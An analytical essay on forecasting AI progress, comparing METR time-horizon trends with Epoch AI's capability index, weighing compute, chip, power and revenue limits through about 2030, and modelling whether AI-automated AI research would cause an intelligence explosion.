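A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Steady improvement in capability will therefore look more sudden on ARC-AGI.

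The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption about progress. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales everything else to match. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that reducing a model's abilities to one number is over-simplified, though the resulting rankings look plausible.

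When it launched the index, Epoch AI noticed that a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If five points always bring a doubling, then

H = H₀ × 2^((C − C₀)/5)

where H is the time horizon and H₀ is its value at some starting capability C₀. The index sits in the exponent, so adding the same number of points every year multiplies the horizon by the same factor every year.

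### Two rates in one record

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the seven-month doubling time with a larger set of 228 tasks and fitted the trend from several starting dates. The table compares these estimates with the newest one and with the ECI's trend, using the five-point rule to convert ECI points into horizon growth.

| Measure | Period | Rate | Growth of the horizon in a year |
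|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, January 2026 | From 2019 | Doubles every 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time horizon, January 2026 | From 2023 | Doubles every 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time horizon, January 2026 | From 2024 | Doubles every 89 days | 17 times |
| Time horizon, November 2026 | Recent models | Doubles about every 3.6 months | 10 times |
| ECI | Before early 2024 | 8.2 points a year | 3.1 times |
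| ECI | Since early 2024 | 15.5 points a year | 8.6 times |

The November figure comes from The Information, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The ECI figures come from Epoch AI's analysis, as summarized by the technology site Tech Jack Solutions.

Changing the base period changes the doubling time by a factor of 2.2 on METR's measure, and the slope by a factor of 1.9 on Epoch AI's. The difference compounds over time. Over two years, METR's time horizon would grow 13-fold if it doubled every 196 days and almost 300-fold if it doubled every 89 days, and a forecaster could describe either as progress at the current rate.

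The rate people call "current" has also changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, describes METR's original plot as showing the horizon doubling every four months. In 2025, METR had reported a doubling time of seven months as its main result and four months as a possible recent acceleration.

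A long base period includes more models, so no single release affects the rate much, but half of its data comes from before companies trained models to reason at length. A short period reflects current methods but includes very few models. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's later fit for the whole period from 2024, on the old set of tasks, gave 109 days, faster than either. That fit included newer models such as Opus 4.5, and a few models near the ends of a two-year window can change the slope considerably.

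The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its old set of 170 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time from 2023 onwards fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but that their difficulty follows a slightly different distribution, so it is now measuring a slightly different thing. METR changed the tasks again between January and November, so the increase in doubling time from 89 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days) between those dates does not show that progress slowed.

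Errors in the human timings seem to affect the trend less. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without treating those timings as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole line without changing its slope. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this.

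For models of 2026, a doubling about every four months is the better reading of "current rate". METR's newest estimate and the recent slope of the ECI are both close to that, though they use largely different tests. A forecaster might still prefer the long-run average of seven months because they think the speed-up was temporary. If much of it came from moving computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success), the gains should fade once that training takes up a large share of the budget. But the forecaster is then predicting a slowdown to the older rate, and should say so.

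### Steady on which scale?

The five-point rule was based on models that existed when the ECI launched. If it stops holding, progress that is steady on one measure will be unsteady on the other.

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for multi-week tasks should find multi-month tasks only a little harder. Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent fewer ECI points than the one before, starting from five points. The doublings then take 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on, and an infinite number of them would take only 50 points in total. If the ECI kept rising in a straight line at 15.5 points a year, it would gain those 50 points in a little over three years. The horizon would then be infinite,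 meaning that the model had at least an even chance of completing tasks of any length.

A reader of Todd's post doubted this argument. Junior software developers who get good at tasks lasting several weeks don't automatically become as good as senior developers at planning and guiding a project that lasts years. Longer work may call for different skills, in which case each doubling of the horizon could require more index points than the last, and the horizon would take longer and longer to double even if the index kept rising steadily. The evidence so far doesn't fit either account especially well. METR compared different curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but few of its tasks were long enough to test what happens with work lasting weeks or months.

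The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder for AI as they got longer. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

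This affects the base-period problem because frontier models crossed the easy stretch just when the trend steepened. In METR's January estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour in February 2025. The scale may explain part of the apparent speed-up, but probably not all of it. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Sonnet 3.7, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling about every 113 days. That growth came well beyond the easy stretch and was still much faster than the long-run rate, but two models with wide margins of error aren't enough evidence to be sure.

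### Why AI is getting harder to measure

METR can measure a model's horizon only if some of its tasks are too hard for the model, and during 2026 it began to run out of hard enough tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, partly because of evidence from Anthropic.

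Longer tasks are expensive to make. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work. In January, METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The lengths assigned to the longest tasks are therefore mainly guesses about how long people would need, and the best models' results now depend on those tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. The exponential trend continued on these tasks, and Faisal reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

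The update also included tasks that call for judgement and can't be scored by a program. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These ratings have no natural unit, so one can't fit a doubling time to them, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

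The fast rate has been measured mostly on work that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such work, and benchmarks for it are the easiest to build. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration are mostly about programming and mathematics, and Epoch cautions that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons in other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A doubling every four months describes checkable software work. Finding out whether it also describes research requires data that until recently nobody outside the AI companies had.

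### Benchmarks and real research work

In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the benchmark trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He converted the ECI scores of each company's models into an 80 per cent time horizon on METR's scale, then compared it with the 80 per cent horizon that the company reports for real research work. The benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

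The gap is larger still for the best model available anywhere. Naam estimates that on 1 September it could complete tasks that would take a person 26.7 hours, with 80 per cent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 per cent of the time at research tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes, and agents at Google at tasks of about nine minutes.

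OpenAI's evidence comes from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, and Google's comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies study work that arises internally, whereas METR uses a fixed set of test problems. OpenAI groups the tasks that researchers delegate to its agents by how long they would take a person. Agents complete 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI says its models do worse on such tasks than on METR's original ones.

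If agents finish 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50 per cent horizon on real work must be around two hours, which is less bleak than "12 minutes". That success rate also helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern" able to do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can do some tasks of that length and still fail at one in five short ones.

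The two kinds of horizon also differ in what they count. METR times people who are new to the project. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code would work faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside the company. Real requests are also often vague, and METR has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Human help works in the other direction. METR's agents work alone, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data had needed at least one human intervention.

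Naam's post takes up three replies from critics. One is that the ECI may be the wrong way to estimate time horizons, since Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from ECI scores rather than measured directly by METR. This is a fair complaint about the 26.7 hours, which is far outside the range where the conversion could have been checked, but it explains little of the factor of 33. At five ECI points per doubling of the horizon, an error that large would be about 25 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's direct measurement of the Mythos preview in May, 3 hours 6 minutes for 80 per cent success, is also already about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

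Another reply is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for something that can't be done, or that the agent lacks the access or information to do, and no model could succeed, however capable. METR removes such tasks from its set. Even a modest number of them would greatly shorten an 80 per cent horizon. Take the model from earlier, with horizons of five hours and one hour, and suppose that 15 per cent of its tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80 per cent of all tasks, it has to succeed at 94 per cent of the possible ones, which it does only at 12 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon therefore falls from one hour to 12 minutes, while its 50 per cent horizon falls by only about a third. If 20 per cent of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80 per cent horizon at all. This is the most serious of the replies, and it suggests comparing real work with benchmarks at 50 per cent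 success, where the gap would probably be smaller.

The last reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic has published less detailed data on its internal work and, when it let METR assess how much AI was speeding up its research, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But an Anthropic lead wouldn't affect the factors of 33 and 41, because those compare OpenAI's and Google's models with themselves. It could explain some of the further factor of about four between those figures and 133 and 177.

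For the current-rate path, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, which is about five doublings, AI's performance on real research tasks would trail its benchmark performance by some 18 months but improve just as fast. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. A fixed share of impossible tasks can't explain the slower growth, because it would keep the two horizons in the same proportion. A change in the tasks might explain it, since OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, and tasks can become more complex without taking a person longer. Four months is also only about one doubling at the benchmark rate, so a small error in the June or October measurement could make the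 growth look much slower or faster than it was.

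## What has to keep growing for the rate to hold?

AI has improved steadily on benchmarks, but the companies that build the models have used several times more resources each year to sustain that pace. They need computing power, or "compute", to run experiments before training, to train the model and to serve it to customers. They also need data, better algorithms, researchers and money. Progress can continue at the current rate only if these inputs keep growing, or if faster growth in some makes up for slower growth in others.

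### How fast each input is growing

Most of the newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. The table's figures for a leading company's total compute and the big cloud companies' spending come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figure for data comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the one for staff comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

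| Input | Growth per year | Period or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training runs | 3.5 times | Frontier models |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | Since 2023 |
| Software efficiency | 3 to 10 times | Very uncertain |
| All compute used by one leading company | About 4 times | OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5 times | Worldwide, since 2024 |
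| Training data | 2.5 times | Average growth of datasets |
| Staff of AI companies | 2.4 times | Since the release of ChatGPT |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times | Recent trend |

The fivefold growth in training compute mainly describes models up to 2025, because companies have disclosed little since then. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it focused on later stages of training on a smaller model.

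A company's total compute may be a better guide, since the final training run uses only a small part of it. OpenAI's total grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing power grew 2.6 times. The first figure also accounts for memory and for communication between chips, which often limit how fast a model runs.

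Software efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year, is the hardest input to measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated it from what customers pay. The price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. When the study looked only at open models, to remove the effects of competition, and divided out cheaper hardware, the fall was about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a best guess of 10 times a year for all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It also gives a reason to doubt a figure that high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not that different. Better data probably explains part of the gain. OpenAI and Anthropic spend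 billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks by trial and error.

Using the lower estimate for software, effective compute grows each year by

3.5 (spending) × 1.49 (compute per dollar) × 3 (software) ≈ 16

The first two factors multiply to 5.2, which agrees with the measured growth in training compute. With Epoch AI's best guess for software, the total would be about 52. Genewein and colleagues got 11.25 because they used total spending on AI hardware, which has grown more slowly than the cost of the largest training runs.

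Software progress probably depends on compute, although multiplying the factors treats the two as independent. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. So a company can gain efficiency from an old invention just by training bigger models. The experiment used tiny models, and applying its result to frontier models is a very large extrapolation. But if the pattern holds, slower growth in compute would slow software progress too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as there is compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually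 stop improving, however good the algorithms became.

### Why steady progress takes exponential growth

Each further step in ability requires multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). Ten times more training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50 per cent correct to about 69. Another tenfold increase would take it to about 83.

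The time horizon behaves similarly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that it rises with effective compute to the power 0.454, so each doubling of the horizon takes about 4.6 times more effective compute. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, the horizon doubles about every 6.7 months, close to the long-run trend. If it grows 52-fold, the horizon doubles every 4.6 months, closer to the recent trend. The match is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the exponent comes from only two families of open models. If a company instead added the same amount of effective compute every year, each doubling would take 4.6 times as long as the one before.

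Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier models' performance to their scale and warn that progress may slow significantly if compute growth does. They probably overstate the share due to scale. In their data, the best model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold between 2023 and early 2025, whereas fivefold growth a year would give about 25-fold in two years. Their best early model is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although the much stronger GPT-4 was already out. Their data also ends in March 2025, so it misses most of the gains from training models to reason. But compute would still explain much of the performance even if its share were far smaller than they estimate.

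### The case for a window that closes around 2030

Some of the recent growth in training compute came from longer training runs, which can't keep lengthening at the same rate. The length of a run has grown about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because waiting for better chips and methods would give better results, and that frontier models will reach this limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

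The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

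To keep quadrupling its computing power each year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year, even with chips improving at 49 per cent a year. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. At that growth rate, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is more than a sixth of today's world output. Companies could spend that much only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

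Staff and data have limits too. A workforce that grows 2.4-fold a year would be 80 times larger in five years, and there aren't 80 times as many experienced AI researchers to hire. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that natural text will run out around 2029 and argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond then unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's scaling would take until about 2050.

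Together these limits suggest that the current rate can hold for a few more years. After that, progress either slows or draws on a new source, most obviously research done by AI itself. For the slower case, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before hitting power and other limits, and assumes that algorithms would improve 1,000-fold alongside them. Spread over a decade, that is growth in effective compute of about five times a year, down from more than ten. Progress at that pace would still be fast by the standards of most technologies.

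### Are chips and power running short?

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that growth would slow even if money were plentiful, because bigger data centres take longer to build. Its example was Hyperion, a Meta site it expected in late 2029 or 2030. The November 2026 figures supersede this. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in about two years.

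Growth at the largest sites may be slowing a little. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record-holder, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If the record rises from that level to Hyperion's by January 2028, it will have doubled about every 11 months, though another site could take the record in between. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites.

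Electricity needs have grown more slowly than computing power because chips have become more efficient. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the power needs of leading systems doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025 needed 300 megawatts. After five more doublings, the largest in 2030 would need nearly 10 gigawatts, about five times what OpenAI used across all its data centres at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, all AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. OpenAI expects to have more than ten gigawatts of its own in 2027, so companies evidently believe they can get the power for a few more years.

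Chip supply looks like the firmer limit. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Shipments of Google's AI chips are evidence against a slowdown, since their total computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The scarce inputs in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, and memory now makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. More factories can relieve such shortages, but someone has to pay for them years in advance.

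Spending trends also fit a growth rate of 2.5 times a year. If the largest cloud companies spend 1.7 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power, the computing power they buy grows about 2.5 times a year. Chip supply will therefore have trouble growing faster unless spending also grows faster.

### Can revenue keep up with spending?

The window argument makes an exception for transformative commercial success, and 2026 has brought something close to it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, compared with compute spending of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter. Anthropic counts sales through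 cloud partners in full, which makes its revenue look somewhat higher.

You and Bye leave open whether this is a lasting trend or a burst caused by coding agents becoming good enough to sell. Revenue that tripled every year would reach the size of the world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow by then unless AI transforms the economy. Growth may already have slowed a little during 2026. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took around four months to double again, which was still faster than in 2025. You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take this comparison literally. Epoch AI finds that compute spending is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, so neither can afford a long pause in revenue growth.

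Lenders can cover the gap for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. In the largest deal, investors lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the debt Broadcom backs but wanted 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion it doesn't back, which is also repaid last.

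Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. But investors have been willing to lend mostly because a richer company shares the risk. Google gives similar support to the data-centre loans, so suppliers back all but about $4.5 billion of the money. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion in upfront costs per gigawatt, that would cost at least $760 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies are on course to spend about that much on everything they build in 2026, and over $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep growing.

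The newer data therefore makes a halt before 2028 look less likely than it did in 2025. It changes the argument about 2030 less, because the leading companies are still growing faster than the world's chip supply and can't keep increasing their share of it indefinitely.

### What slower compute growth would do to the dates

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown would delay longer time horizons. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Algorithms improve according to

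dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

where E is the compute available for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E stays constant, A keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. To keep A growing at a steady percentage, E has to grow exponentially. Slower compute growth therefore hurts twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. If experiments and training runs keep the same shares of a company's compute, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. Including research staff as a separate input changes this only slightly, to a fall of about 45 per cent.

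They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that projection, AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50 per cent chance of success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

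By the same rule, progress would slow if a leading company's compute growth fell from 4 times a year to 2.5 times, the rate at which new chip supply is growing. Doublings would come about two-thirds as often, which is the ratio of log 2.5 to log 4. A seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about ten and a half months, and a 3.6-month doubling time to about five and a half. If spending stopped rising and only chips improved, the seven-month doubling time would eventually become about two years.

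The evidence for proportionality is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models within each family share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. With such diminishing gains included in the forecast, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

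Their dates for month-long tasks are also out of date, because they started from the seven-month doubling trend. The Mythos preview's 50 per cent horizon was probably above 15 hours in May 2026, about three and a half doublings short of a working month. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month around the middle of 2027, before the forecast slowdown begins. The delay would then affect projects lasting many months or years.

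The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone drive the acceleration, because it assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. If automated researchers could find better algorithms without many more experiments, the delays would shrink or disappear. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that this help could come late, about two years after the window would close. That date depends most on how quickly returns to software research diminish and how quickly more capable models take over research tasks.

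## Could AI take over AI research without an intelligence explosion?

AI could take over AI research without an intelligence explosion if improving AI gets harder faster than AI gets better at the work. Most of the dispute about an explosion is over the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort put into it doubles. In the simplest model, progress that AI drives by itself speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1.

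### A model with a single number

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let R be all the research done on it so far. In the standard model,

A = R<sup>r</sup>

in units where both start at 1. To double A, researchers have to multiply R by 2<sup>1/r</sup>. With r = 0.7 that factor is 2.69, so each doubling of A needs 2.69 times as much research as the one before.

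Now suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Each time A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research a day. The next doubling therefore takes 2.69 ÷ 2, or about 1.35 times as long as the last, and progress fades. For any r, the ratio is

2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

With r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before but takes only about 0.89 times as long, because AI improves faster than the difficulty grows. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the next ones take 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 and so on, and infinitely many doublings take only about nine units in total.

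The table shows how long a given number of doublings takes, counted in units of the first.

| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | Time if r = 0.7 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 9.9 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 53 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 1,100 | 20 | 8.3 |

With r = 1.2, the first five doublings take four units of time, compared with five under steady exponential growth. Noisy measurements could easily hide that difference.

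Even if r is below 1 and there is no explosion, AI taking over research could push progress well above the current rate. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. So the pace would probably jump at the takeover, whatever r is. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every six months and the jump makes research ten times faster. The first doubling then takes 18 days. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the ninth takes more than six months again. But by the end of the eighth, about 17 months after the takeover, software is 256 times as efficient as it was at the start, compared with about seven times on the old trend.

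### What changes if the supply of chips keeps growing

The same formula describes steady progress when people do the research. If research effort doubles every year, cumulative effort soon doubles every year too, and with r = 0.7 software becomes about 1.6 (2<sup>0.7</sup>) times as efficient each year. Growth continues at that rate as long as the effort keeps doubling every year.

If AI does the research instead and companies keep buying chips, research effort grows for two reasons: there are more chips, and each one does more. Write a for the number of times software efficiency doubles in a year and c for the number of times the stock of chips doubles. Research effort then doubles a + c times a year. Software efficiency doubles r times as often as research effort does, so a = r(a + c), which gives

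a = c × r / (1 − r)

for any r below 1. The table compares the long-run growth of software in the two cases.

| r | People do the research, and effort doubles yearly | AI does the research, and chips double yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times a year | 2 times a year |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times a year | 5 times a year |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times a year | 512 times a year |

With r = 0.7, automation more than triples the yearly growth factor and then leaves it constant. With r = 0.9, progress is still not self-sustaining in the strict sense, but software improves 512-fold a year, which would feel like an explosion. Progress can therefore speed up greatly even if r stays below the threshold of 1. AI could take over research and leave the rate roughly where it is only if r is well below 1 or something other than AI labour holds research back.

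### When experiments are the bottleneck

AI labour is only one input to research. If other inputs stay scarce, each doubling of AI efficiency might multiply research output by 2<sup>φ</sup>, with φ less than 1, instead of by 2. Each doubling would then take 2<sup>1/r − φ</sup> times as long as the last, so progress would accelerate only if r × φ were above 1. That requires φ to be above 0.83 if r = 1.2, or above 0.5 if r = 2.

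Of the inputs to AI research, forecasters argue most about computing power for experiments. The next table shows how research output changes if a company multiplies its researchers, human or artificial, but keeps its experimental compute fixed. In the first case, labour and compute substitute freely for each other. In the last case, half of research time goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, so even infinitely fast thinking only halves the total time. The middle case lies between them.

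| Researchers | Free substitution: (L + K)/2 | Partial substitution: √(LK) | Weak substitution: 2/(1/L + 1/K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

L stands for research labour and K for experimental compute, held at 1. If labour is only a weak substitute for compute in AI research, a million automated researchers with today's chips would at most double the pace, and φ would fall towards zero as their number grew.

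Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which case is right. They fitted two versions of the model to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour came out as substitutes in the baseline version, but as complements, each of little use without the other, in the version that allows for the growing size of the best models.

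The data can't settle this. If a company multiplies its staff and chips by ten, all three formulas in the table give exactly ten. They differ only when the mix changes, and AI companies have hired people and bought chips at the same time, with few exceptions among four companies over a decade. No company has tried anything close to the case that matters, in which there is vastly more research labour per chip.

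The two versions differ over how to count experiments, which is also the main point of dispute about an explosion. Suppose better algorithms let researchers run the same experiment on half the chips. Then each doubling of A doubles the number of experiments as well as the labour, so both L and K grow and the bottleneck disappears. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relies on this argument and points out that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. But if an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the newest model, companies have to use the savings to make experiments bigger, and they can run no more of them than before on a fixed number of chips. Some research questions are probably of each kind, which would put φ between 0 and 1.

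Training time is a related obstacle. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a chain of AI systems, each of which has to be trained before it can create the next. If each system takes at least three months and doubles efficiency, software can improve at most 16-fold a year, however good the researchers are. Forethought again answers, in the 2025 report, that efficiency gains can shorten training runs. They can, but a company that uses all of a gain to shorten a run has none left to make the model more capable.

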